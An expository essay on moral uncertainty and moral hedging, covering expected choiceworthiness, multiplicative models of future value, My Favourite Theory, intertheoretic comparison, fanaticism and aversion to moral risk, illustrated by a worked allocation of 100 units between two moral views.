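# Moral hedging against a single catastrophic error

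## How one moral error could cost most of the future's value

Moral hedging means choosing an option that is tolerable under several moral views, even if another option would be better under the view that seems most likely. The idea belongs to the study of moral uncertainty, or how people should act when they do not know which moral view is correct. Catholic theologians were debating a version of this problem by the sixteenth century, but modern philosophers took it up late. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) counted one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length. Some philosophers have since considered how a technologically advanced civilisation should use its resources, which might one day include other star systems. If it commits everything to one moral view and that view is wrong, it may lose most of what it could have achieved.

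### Moral uncertainty and credence

Moral uncertainty is different from ignorance of the facts. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows this but doesn't know whether it is morally permissible to buy the meal, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Further research into malaria won't resolve that uncertainty.

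A person's credence in a moral view is the probability they give to its being correct. Each view ranks the available options by their choiceworthiness, the strength of the moral reasons for choosing them. If the views score options numerically, a person can calculate an option's expected choiceworthiness by averaging its scores across the views, weighted by their credence in each.

Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, give an example that shows why someone might hedge. Suppose you have 60 per cent credence that only consequences matter and 40 per cent credence in a view on which killing is very wrong even when it does moderate good. Killing someone would now have slightly better consequences than not killing. If you follow the more likely view, you kill. But if, for illustration, killing gains 1 on the first view and loses 100 on the second, its credence-weighted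 average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 100 = −39.4. Refraining is a moral hedge because it gives up little if only consequences matter and avoids something terrible if the other view is right. The arithmetic assumes that the 1 and the 100 are on the same scale, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons between theories make sense.

Calling a moral view "correct" does not have to assume that objective moral facts exist. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that people who deny such facts can take the "correct" view to mean the preferences they would hold after some ideal process of reflection. They too can end up with a future that they would condemn after such reflection.

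### Measuring what a future is worth

Claiming that a civilisation has lost "most" of the future's value requires a way to measure that value. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill measure it using gambles. They assign extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They value any other future by finding the gamble between these two outcomes that would be exactly as good as getting that future for certain. If that gamble has a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction, the future has a value of 0.3.

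A mostly-great future is one with a value above 0.5, which means that having it for certain is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. The 0.5 threshold has no special significance, because the scale is defined so that going from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth just as much as going from 0.1 to 0.2.

A future can miss this mark and still be wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over and animals suffer very little. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a short summary of the essay, they compare this world with a gamble that offers a 10 per cent chance of a best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuition strongly favours the common-sense utopia,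 but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken. This conclusion is hard to accept, and they spend much of the essay defending it.

Whether one moral error could lose most of the future's value depends partly on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value, so a happy solar system has a tiny fraction of the value a happy galaxy could have. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling as resources grow, and the common-sense utopia may already be near it.

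### Two ways to get it wrong

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about errors that a rich, peaceful and contented society could make without noticing. One concerns wellbeing. Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains good experiences. Others think that knowledge, friendship and beauty also count in their own right, and still others that what matters is getting what you want. At present the disagreement hardly affects practice, since money, education and health help people on all of these accounts. But it would matter a great deal to a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds. It might fill its territory with "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss with no autonomy or growth. If friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, almost everything of value would be missing. If it instead created rich lives full of striving and achievement, and only experience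 matters, it would have wasted resources that could have supported far more bliss.

The use of space is the other example. Some environmentalist and suffering-focused views imply that settling other star systems would be a moral catastrophe and that most of the reachable cosmos should remain a nature preserve. On views that count a planet of flourishing lives as better than barren rock, keeping that preserve would be the catastrophe, or at least would lose most of what was possible. No choice is obviously safe, including leaving everything alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first waves of settlement to capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, so a mistaken rule for dividing them could also produce lock-in, a state in which a decision or set of values can no longer be changed.

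Neither mistake would necessarily make anyone unhappy. The inhabitants of the wrong future could be delighted with it, and might have engineered their own preferences to ensure this. They may therefore never make the complaints that usually alert a society to its failures.

### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to explain why one mistake could do so much damage when everything else has gone well. In the model, the value of a future is the product of its scores on *N* factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each score is between 0 and 1, with every score in that range equally likely, and the scores are independent of one another.

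A footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* gives an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, which sounds like a good future, but their product is 0.021. Changing the 0.03 to 0.9 raises the product to about 0.64.

In this model, a future's value is the product of *N* independent factors that each average one half, so the average value is 2^−*N*. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile, where the value is 0.48, as the best feasible future. A future better than three quarters of the alternatives therefore achieves only about 7 per cent of the best feasible value, and only about one future in 65 is mostly-great.

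Almost all of this depends on multiplying the factors, which assumes that a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. If the factors can compensate for one another completely, so that value is their average, a zero on one of five factors removes at most a fifth of the total, and more than two thirds of futures are mostly-great.

| How the five factors combine | Mean | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Futures worth more than half the 99.9th percentile |
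|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.48 | about 1.5% |
| Multiplied, all five scores equal | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.995 | about 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 | about 69% |

Whether to multiply or add the factors is a moral question, so it can't be settled with the model. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the analogy of a person whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression or chronic pain, and who may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the most fortunate. Multiplying seems right for some combinations, since a hedonist would see no value in a civilisation of beings who feel nothing, however large it grew. It is less convincing for others, since a happy and free society with somewhat too little diversity doesn't seem nearly worthless. A realistic view would probably multiply some factors and add others.

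The result also depends heavily on the flat distribution of scores. If wealth and better reasoning kept every score between 0.8 and 1, the mean for five factors multiplied together would be 0.59. And because no score can fall below zero, the model excludes futures worse than extinction, including some of the outcomes people fear most.

The future's expected value also depends on whether the factors are independent. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill considers what happens when they rise and fall together. If five factors always share the same score, the mean value rises from 1/32 to 1/6, even though no individual factor has improved on average. The best futures improve too, so the mean rises less as a share of the 99.9th percentile, from about 6.5 to 17 per cent. One decision-maker who might get everything right could therefore be a better bet than many who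 will almost certainly get some things right and others wrong. MacAskill finds this argument intriguing but urges caution, given the terrible record of centralised power.

In the discussion beneath *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a commenter objects that if value is this fragile, fixing one factor still leaves a failure, because society will get several of the others wrong. A co-author replies that this holds if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five. The arithmetic supports this. Getting one factor exactly right doubles the mean, which raises it from 1/32 to 1/16 with five factors but leaves it indistinguishable from zero with a hundred.

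Finally, the model draws its futures at random, as if nobody were trying to shape them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this comparison in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) to warn against inferring that humanity will miss a target because it is narrow. People might come to agree on the right view, or a minority who hold it might get much of what they want by trading with everyone else. After weighing these possibilities, MacAskill estimates that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1 per cent. A revision that large is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure, but even the higher estimate implies an expected loss of most of the future's potential value.

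### Four protections, and who is hedging

Philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid relying entirely on one moral view that may be wrong. A decision-maker can divide resources among rival views, perhaps in proportion to how likely she thinks each is to be true. Or she can consult a moral parliament, in which imagined delegates, allotted to the views in the same proportion, bargain and vote. A civilisation can maintain many communities with different values, so that no one view governs everywhere. It can also postpone irreversible commitments, such as claims on other star systems, until people have had longer to work out what is valuable.

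Hedging by one uncertain person differs from hedging by a society whose members disagree. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe Jane, who intends to give away her fortune and is torn between two moral theories. One implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, the other that she should support local soup kitchens. Because both theories are in Jane's head and she owns all the money, she has to imagine a representative for each theory if she wants to decide by bargaining.

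Moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that each considers an improvement. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. Neither has to doubt their own moral view. Similarly, a society could split its resources sixty–forty between two camps, each certain of its own view, and the split would reflect their bargaining power or some idea of fairness rather than uncertainty. If everyone in a society had the same divided credences, they would have plenty to hedge against but couldn't make moral trades, because they wouldn't disagree.

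The share of citizens who hold a view is not the probability that it is correct, though disagreement among thoughtful people may be a reason for each of them to be less sure. Barrett and Schmidt point out a related problem: moral uncertainty theory describes what an individual should do given her credences, but it is unclear whose credences a government should use.

### One hundred units

Suppose a single decision-maker controls 100 units of resources and has a credence of 0.6 in moral view A and 0.4 in moral view B. On each view, units devoted to that view's purposes have value, while units devoted to the other's have none but do no harm. Both views are linear, so 80 units devoted to a view's purposes are worth twice as much on that view as 40.

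She can give all 100 units to A, all to B, or divide them between the two. If she gives them all to A, there is a 0.4 chance that she produces nothing of value. If she gives 60 to A and 40 to B, she achieves 60 per cent of what was possible if A is correct and 40 per cent if B is. Her best choice depends on whether a unit of value on view A matters as much as a unit on view B, and on how much she should be willing to give up to avoid ending with nothing.

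## The case for backing one option instead of splitting

If a unit of value on view A matters as much as a unit on view B, and the decision-maker cares only about the average result, she should give everything to A. Each unit of resources has a 0.6 chance of doing good if she gives it to A, compared with 0.4 for B. Because both views are linear, this holds for every unit, so she never has a reason to switch to B.

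The rule behind this answer is to choose an option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is its average score weighted by credence. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule as the default way to act under moral uncertainty. If A gets a share *s* of the 100 units, the average is 100 × [0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*)], or 40 + 20*s*. This rises steadily with *s*, so it is highest when A gets all 100 units.

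| Units to A / B | Value if A is correct | Value if B is correct | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 60 / 40 | 60 | 40 | 52 | 40 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 / 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 |

A sixty–forty split therefore loses her 8 units of expected value, about 13 per cent of what she could have had, and an even split loses 10. The loss grows as her credences become more lopsided. At 0.51 and 0.49 she should still give everything to A, but an even split would lose only 1 unit out of 51. At 0.9 and 0.1 it would lose 40 out of 90.

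Maximising expected value can favour the less likely view. If view A has a probability of 0.6 and view B has a probability of 0.4, but a unit devoted to B matters twice as much if B is true as a unit devoted to A does if A is true, then each unit has an expected value of 0.6 when devoted to A and 0.8 when devoted to B. All 100 units should therefore go to B.

### Why average at all?

MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should treat moral uncertainty as they treat other uncertainty. It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike the outcomes of coin tosses, couldn't have been otherwise, because the same is true of mathematics. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7.

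In another example, Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might need to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre.

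This supports using the same rule for moral and factual uncertainty, but it doesn't establish that the rule should be a plain average. MacAskill and colleagues are open to giving extra weight to bad outcomes if people should also do so under factual uncertainty. The result that everything should go to A therefore assumes that moral risk aversion is a mistake. Kaczmarek and colleagues also question the analogy itself, because a gambler can measure every outcome at a casino table in dollars, whereas rival moral views have no obvious common unit.

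### When averaging favours a split

Even someone who cares only about the average should split when returns diminish within each view. If value on each view grows with the square root of the units devoted to it, so that quadrupling the units doubles the value, the best allocation is about 69 units to A and 31 to B. This gives an average of 7.2, compared with 6 if everything goes to A. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, the best split is exactly sixty–forty. A donor might face diminishing returns like these because each cause's best projects run out, but a civilisation dividing billions of similar galaxies might not.

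The gains from splitting are largest when one view is easy to satisfy. Suppose A and B each have a maximum value of 100, and A is linear, but B is bounded and reaches 90 per cent of its maximum with one unit. Giving B one unit and A the other 99 yields an average of 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 90 = 95.4, compared with 60 for giving everything to A.

MacAskill and colleagues give a similar example without any resources to divide. Rebecca has equal credence in two theories of a good life, one based on pleasure and the other on self-realisation. She could choose decadence, seclusion and study, or a middle path in which she gives up only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. The middle path does best on average because it achieves nearly everything on both theories. A decision-maker dividing 100 units between two linear views has no such option, since every unit she gives to one view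 is lost to the other.

Sometimes the best compromise is to put everything into an option that neither view ranks first. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. Her savings could fund a fertility programme that would lead to two more births or a contraception programme that would lead to two fewer. If she splits the money between them, the effects cancel out. Both views approve of bed nets against malaria, though each prefers its own programme, so Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that she should spend everything on bed nets. They still favour proportional splitting in more ordinary cases, but acknowledge that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supported it.

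### Following the most likely view

A simpler argument for concentration doesn't use averages. According to My Favourite Theory, people should act on the moral view they think is most likely to be correct. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). Following the theory also means giving all 100 units to A, even if a unit mattered far more on view B. The theory is attractive because nobody has to compare what a unit is worth on one view with what it is worth on the other.

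But the answer depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the decision-maker realises that view A comes in two slightly different versions, each with a credence of 0.3. View B, at 0.4, is now her favourite, so all 100 units move to B, even though she is no less confident in the idea behind A. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two versions as one theory only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves people with a tiny credence in any one theory. Someone with 98 per cent credence in giving priority to the worse off, spread over 98 versions that differ slightly in how much priority to give, would have to follow utilitarianism if she considered it 2 per cent likely. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, answers that if those 98 versions obviously belong together, there must be a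 sensible way of grouping theories that My Favourite Theory can use.

Gustafsson has since rejected My Favourite Theory for another reason. In one example, you have equal credence in two theories and are about to read an argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6, though you don't know which. You will then choose between a gamble, worth 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, you should gamble whichever theory gains support. But whichever theory is correct, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will support it, so always gambling has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory. Always compromising gives 4 on each. My Favourite Theory therefore requires a plan that is worse on both theories, and Gustafsson reaches this result without comparing value across theories.

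The argument counts against My Favourite Theory but not against concentration in general. In Gustafsson's case, compromise sacrifices little value. With the 100 units it sacrifices much more, and the same reasoning favours backing one view. Suppose the decision-maker starts with equal credences. If she gives everything to whichever view the new argument supports, she can expect 60 units on each view, compared with 52 if she gives the newly favoured view 60 units and the other 40, and 50 if she always splits evenly. Before the new argument arrives, full commitment to the eventual favourite is therefore the better plan on both linear views.

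### The integrity objection

Some critics accept that hedging is coherent and common but think it is incompatible with moral integrity. In their view, a person of integrity acts on her convictions even though she might be mistaken, so someone who hedges betrays her own values by letting her doubts govern what she does.

Hedging can mean knowingly doing wrong. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is evenly divided over whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third is slightly wrong on both, so she is certain to act wrongly if she takes it. The same is true of someone who splits 100 units between two views that each demand all of them.

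MacAskill and colleagues think that Susan should still take the third option. In their view, a conscientious person won't deliberately do what she believes is wrong instead of something she believes is right, but Susan has no belief about which option is right. The integrity objection is more persuasive when a person compromises a firm conviction to insure against being wrong. Someone who is only 60 per cent confident in a view has no firm conviction to compromise, and she would misrepresent her own beliefs by acting as though she were sure. Integrity seems an even weaker reason to back one option when she is deciding how to use resources that belong to everyone.

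### Putting moral views on one scale

Expected choiceworthiness requires comparing theories, and when the views are linear, that comparison can determine the whole allocation. If one unit on view B is worth 1.4 units on view A, all 100 should go to A, but if it is worth 1.6, all 100 should go to B.

Moral theories rarely supply these exchange rates. Gustafsson gives the example of total and average utilitarianism. Raising average wellbeing by one unit in a population of eight billion raises total wellbeing by eight billion units. If a unit of average wellbeing counts the same as a unit of total wellbeing, average utilitarianism will have almost no influence on most choices, but any other rate looks arbitrary. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* describes someone torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent. Suppose she may kill one person if it saves at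 least seven. It is hard to see why the right threshold would be seven rather than six or twelve.

Tarsney argues that comparison is still possible when theories share some of their content. Suppose Clara is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does too. Both of her theories give pleasure the same value, so she can use it as the common unit. She has 0.6 credence that only pleasure matters and 0.4 that beauty matters too. One option produces 10 units of pleasure, and another produces 5 units plus beauty that the second theory values at 15 more. The second option has the higher expected value, at 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 11 compared with 10. This method could help a civilisation choose between "happiness machines" and richer lives if its rival theories give pleasure the same value. Tarsney concedes that they might not, for instance if one theory treats value as an objective fact and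 the other treats it as a projection of human attitudes.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that choiceworthiness is a quantity like mass, which can have the same magnitude whichever theory is true. On this account, a version of utilitarianism that ranks options in the usual way but makes everything twice as important is a separate theory from the ordinary version. People then have to decide how much credence to give each version, using the same intuitions and arguments as in the rest of ethics. This makes comparisons between theories meaningful but gives little help in finding the right comparison.

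Others look for a formula. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill test several on three utilitarian views with equal credence, using these illustrative values:

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

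On these numbers, the average value of common-sense utopia is 0.533, so a guarantee of it is as good as a 53.3 per cent chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. On the unbounded view alone, a one in 10,000 chance would be as good as the guarantee. The average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views, an assumption Moorhouse and MacAskill call arbitrary.

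They then compare two strategies. A safety-focused option offers a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest divided equally between the best future and extinction. An upside-focused option offers a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The ranking depends on the scaling method:

- **Extinction to best.** If the views agree on the size of this gap, safety wins easily. On the values in the table it scores 0.53, while the upside-focused option scores about −333, far worse than extinction, because one view puts dystopia at −10,000.
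- **Worst to best.** This is a form of range scaling, in which every view has the same distance between its worst and best outcomes. It shrinks that −10,000, and on the same values the upside-focused option wins narrowly, by about 0.17 to 0.14.
- **Variance.** This method makes the typical spread of value around the mean equal on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the two options close, with safety slightly ahead.
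- **Pairwise.** Here they look for shared judgements, as Tarsney does. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above seem to agree about how bad suffering is, and the two bounded views seem to agree about good futures. Linking these judgements gives the unbounded view by far the largest stakes, and the upside-focused option wins easily.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject scaling by extreme outcomes because it makes ethics depend absurdly on astronomy. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who scaled her views by the best and worst feasible futures would have had to give the unbounded view a billion times less influence over familiar choices. Gustafsson shows that range scaling recommends the same self-defeating gambles as My Favourite Theory if it is applied only to the options available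 at the time. So does variance scaling, which seems fairer because it aims to give each view equal influence. Using a wider set of options can avoid this, but he objects that choices then depend on options that are no longer available.

### Tiny credences in enormous stakes

If larger stakes can make up for a lower credence, a view that almost nobody believes could determine what everyone should do. Suppose the decision-maker has a credence of 0.001 in a third linear view, on which each unit matters a thousand times as much as it does on view A. A unit devoted to this view has an expected value of 1, compared with about 0.6 for A, so all 100 units should go to it, even though she is 99.9 per cent sure that they will be wasted. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Barrett observes in *In Defence of Moderation* that it looks like an obvious counterexample to ranking options by expected value.

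Infinite stakes are a worse problem for averaging across moral theories. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent sure that he should, but has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so letting the ten people die has the better average. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save them is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an infinitely bad term in their averages, and averaging can't rank them.

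Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, defends accepting fanatical verdicts. One argument is that it seems like an improvement to trade a good for a slightly smaller chance of a vastly greater one, and anyone who keeps making such trades will eventually exchange a certain good for a minuscule chance of an astronomical one. MacAskill and colleagues think it is overconfident to give fanatical theories no credence at all, as some would prefer. If all one's intellectual peers came to accept such a theory after long reflection, that would surely be some evidence for it.

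The main reply to the fanaticism objection is that ordinary decision theory has the same problem, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. Baker (2024) doubts this in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. A gambler can avoid fanaticism by having bounded preferences, so that no prize is valuable enough to justify a terrible bet. But a morally uncertain person can't limit how much value other people's theories assign. On total utilitarianism, each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, without limit. A bounded version is a rival theory, and she would still have some credence in the original.

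MacAskill and colleagues also suggest changing the scale used to compare the theories. Doug's two theories could agree on how wrong a lie is, but not on how good it is to save a life. Lying would then be only finitely wrong, and under absolutism saving lives would matter just enough to break ties. If Doug gives this way of comparing the theories even a ninety-ninth of the credence he gives absolutism, lying comes out better on average. MacAskill and colleagues admit that the original comparison seems more natural. The suggestion also doesn't help with theories whose stakes are finite but enormous.

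Variance scaling would prevent any theory from dominating merely because it assigns huge stakes to everything. Baker argues that this sacrifices the rule's sensitivity to stakes, which was a main reason for preferring it to My Favourite Theory. In one of Baker's examples, someone with two-thirds credence in utilitarianism and one-third in Kantian ethics could lie to avoid a moment of social awkwardness. Lying gains 1 on the first theory and loses 110 on the second, so under the plain average she should be honest. If she scales the theories using only these two options, the gaps become equal, and she should lie because she has more credence in utilitarianism.

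In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins traces both fanaticism and the problem of comparison to the way decision rules assign values to options. Makins's alternative is to ask how much the decision-maker herself would want each option if a given theory were true. Her answers would all be on one scale, and a theory could assign an outcome a thousand times the value without her wanting it a thousand times as much. Another alternative is bargaining between the views, though in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it an open question whether bargaining improves on averaging with a suitable scale.

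## The case for splitting from aversion to moral risk

A decision-maker may find A and B easy to compare, know that splitting lowers the average payoff, and still want to split. Moral risk aversion would explain why. A morally risk-averse person prefers a surer, lower moral payoff to a riskier one with a higher average, where the risk is that a moral view is wrong. A sixty–forty split guarantees her at least 40 units of value, while full commitment to A could yield none.

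The variance of a gamble measures how widely its results spread around the average. Let *s* be A's share of the resources, and let 1 be the most that either view could achieve. She gets *s* if A is correct and 1 − *s* if B is, so the results differ by 2*s* − 1. The variance of a gamble with two possible results is the product of their probabilities times the square of the difference between them, which here is 0.24(2*s* − 1)².

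The variance is 0.24 when A gets everything, 0.0096 at sixty–forty and zero at an even split. Moving from full commitment to sixty–forty therefore removes 96 per cent of the variance and lowers the average by 13 per cent. The trade-off is especially good for the first ten units she moves, which remove 36 per cent of the variance and lower the average only from 60 to 58.

An investor reduces variance by holding many shares whose prices don't all move together. Splitting between two moral views can reduce variance unusually well. In the example, exactly one of the views is correct, so B succeeds whenever A fails.

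### Diminishing returns and risk aversion

Square roots and logarithms also produced splits in the previous section, where they described how each extra unit of resources added less value than the last. Here every unit adds the same value, and the curve describes the decision-maker's attitude to risking that value.

Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, separate the two with an example about money. Most people would rather have an astronomical fortune for certain than an even chance of double that fortune or nothing. This preference needn't mean they are averse to risk in value, because the second fortune would add little to their lives.

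Diminishing returns are part of a moral view, so someone who accepts a linear view has ruled them out. Risk aversion has to come from outside the moral view, which makes it harder to justify. Going from 0 to 10 units of value is, by definition, as big an improvement as going from 90 to 100. If the decision-maker gives the first improvement more weight, she needs a reason that isn't already counted in the units of value.

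### How large a share?

Suppose she scores each possible result by the logarithm of its value and maximises the average score, 0.6 log *s* + 0.4 log(1 − *s*). The arithmetic is the same as for diminishing returns, so A again gets 60 units, matching her credence. If she uses square roots instead, A gets about 69. With a more cautious score, −1/value, A gets only 55.

The worst-case rule ranks each option only by the view on which it does worst. It favours an even split, which guarantees 50. Her credences make no difference, so she would still give B half even if she thought it only 1 per cent likely to be correct.

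Lara Buchak defends a different approach, called rank-dependent, which leaves the values alone and reweights the probabilities. It scores an option by taking the worst possible result and adding the possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on how likely the improvement is. A risk-averse person gives a 0.6 chance a weight *w* below 0.6. If A gets a share *s* of at least half, the score is (1 − *s*) + *w*(2*s* − 1). Raising *s* lowers the first term and raises the second. If *w* is more than one half, the second change is larger, so she should give everything to A. If *w* is less than one half, she should split evenly.

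For example, someone who squares probabilities gives a 0.6 chance a weight of 0.36. For her, an even split scores 50, a sixty–forty split scores 47.2, and giving everything to A scores 36. She would keep splitting evenly until her credence in A passed about 0.71, then switch to giving A everything, and she would not choose sixty–forty at any credence.

The last column of the table shows what happens if a unit matters twice as much on view B as on view A.

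| Rule | Units to A | Units to A if B's units matter twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 100 | 0 |
| Average square root | 69 | 53 |
| Average logarithm | 60 | 60 |
| Average of −1/value | 55 | 63 |
| Rank-dependent, squared probabilities | 50 | 67 |
| Worst case | 50 | 67 |

Risk aversion alone therefore doesn't imply shares in proportion to credence. Only the logarithm does, and someone can be risk-averse without using it. Very cautious rules also respond oddly to stakes. When B's units start to matter more, the worst-case rule gives B fewer of them, because B now needs fewer to match A. The rule also assumes that one view's share does no harm according to the other view. If it does do harm, the rule's advice can reverse.

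The logarithm has the special advantage that the decision-maker doesn't have to know the exchange rate between the views, which is often what she is least sure of. Doubling the importance of B's units adds the same constant to the score of every split, so the best split stays at sixty–forty. The logarithm also limits fanaticism. The third view, with a credence of 0.001, received all 100 units under plain averaging but now gets only a tenth of a unit. However, achieving nothing counts as infinitely bad, so she must give something to every view in which she has any credence.

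### A common zero

She still has to compare the theories when she uses the logarithm. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, points out that plain averaging requires comparing only units, or how much a gain on one view matters relative to a gain on the other. Risk aversion also requires comparing levels. She has to judge whether an outcome would be better if A is correct than the same outcome or a different one would be if B is correct, because otherwise she can't tell which case is the bad one.

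This can change the whole allocation. Suppose some past wrongs matter under B but not under A, so the total starts 100 units lower if B is correct. Giving everything to B would then raise the total to zero if B is correct, and the total can't fall below zero if A is correct. Under the worst-case rule, she now gives B all 100 units. Under plain averaging, she still gives everything to A, because the past wrongs lower every option's average by 40 units.

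The sixty–forty split therefore depends on both views starting from zero, as well as on the logarithmic rule. If both views already had 50 units from elsewhere, the rule would give A 70 of the new 100, bringing its total to 120 of the 200.

### What everyone else is doing

A single donor usually adds to what others have already given. Suppose other people have devoted 900 units to A and 100 to B, and the decision-maker has 100 more to give. She has the same credences as before and is averse to risk in the total value achieved. Without her gift, that total is 900 if A is correct and 100 if B is. Giving to A would raise the better result by a ninth, to 1,000, while giving to B would double the worse result to 200.

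Under the logarithmic rule, she would like A to have 660 of the world's 1,100 units. A already has more, so she should give everything to B, the view she thinks less likely, as she should under the square-root and worst-case rules. Under the logarithmic rule, she should split her gift only if the others have given A between 560 and 660 of their 1,000 units. If she had only one unit to give, that range would be one unit wide, and she should almost always give it all to one side.

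*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example about ambiguity aversion, the dislike of gambles whose probabilities are unclear. Catalina can build relationships with two political parties before an election, and the stronger her relationship with the winner, the more she can improve the nation's welfare. If she wants to be sure of having some influence, she should befriend both parties. If she dislikes ambiguity about the nation's welfare, she should tend to concentrate on the party whose victory she expects to be worse.

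Aversion to moral risk is a better argument for a civilisation to split its resources than for a donor to split a donation. A donor can balance what other donors give, but a civilisation deciding how to use everything it controls has no other donors, so it has to do the splitting itself.

### The desire to make a difference

Many donors split their money between charities anyway. Greaves and colleagues describe Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give to a malaria charity or a deworming charity. He thinks each has a 50 per cent chance of doing no net good in the long run. By splitting, he might reduce the chance that he achieves nothing from 50 to 25 per cent. Greaves and colleagues point out that this gives him a reason to split only if he is averse to risk in the difference he makes, rather than in how good the world is.

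They argue that such a preference conflicts with benevolence, the desire that things go better. In one of their examples, a fair coin determines how good the world will be:

| Option | World's value if heads | World's value if tails | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – |
| First option | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| Second option | 10 | 20 + *x* | 0 or 20 + *x* |

The first option gives the world an even chance of a value of 20 or 10. The second gives it an even chance of 20 + *x* or 10, which is plainly better for the world if *x* is positive. But someone averse to risk in her own contribution will choose the first if *x* is small enough, because it guarantees that she makes a difference of 10. If she scores her contribution by its square root, she will choose the first for any *x* below 20.

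The preference can also make groups do worse. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives and does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed, so together they are certain to save four lives without doing harm. But each chooses the safe project to avoid the risk of saving nobody, so together they save the same number of lives and do some harm.

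Moral hedgers could make the same mistake. Suppose two donors have 100 units each, and dividing a donation wastes one unit in overheads. If one donor backs A and the other backs B, each view gets 100 units. If both donors split evenly, each view gets 99, which is worse whichever view is correct. But a donor who can't bear that her own gift might be worthless will split anyway.

One repair in *Better difference-making views* is to compare outcomes without regard to which state of the world produces them. In the coin example, we would compare an option's worse result with the worse result of doing nothing, and its better result with the better one. The first option then adds 10 to each, while the second adds 10 to the worse and 10 + *x* to the better, so the second wins, as it should. Another repair is to stop using inaction as the baseline for every comparison. Both repairs make the donor's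 preferences less about her own record.

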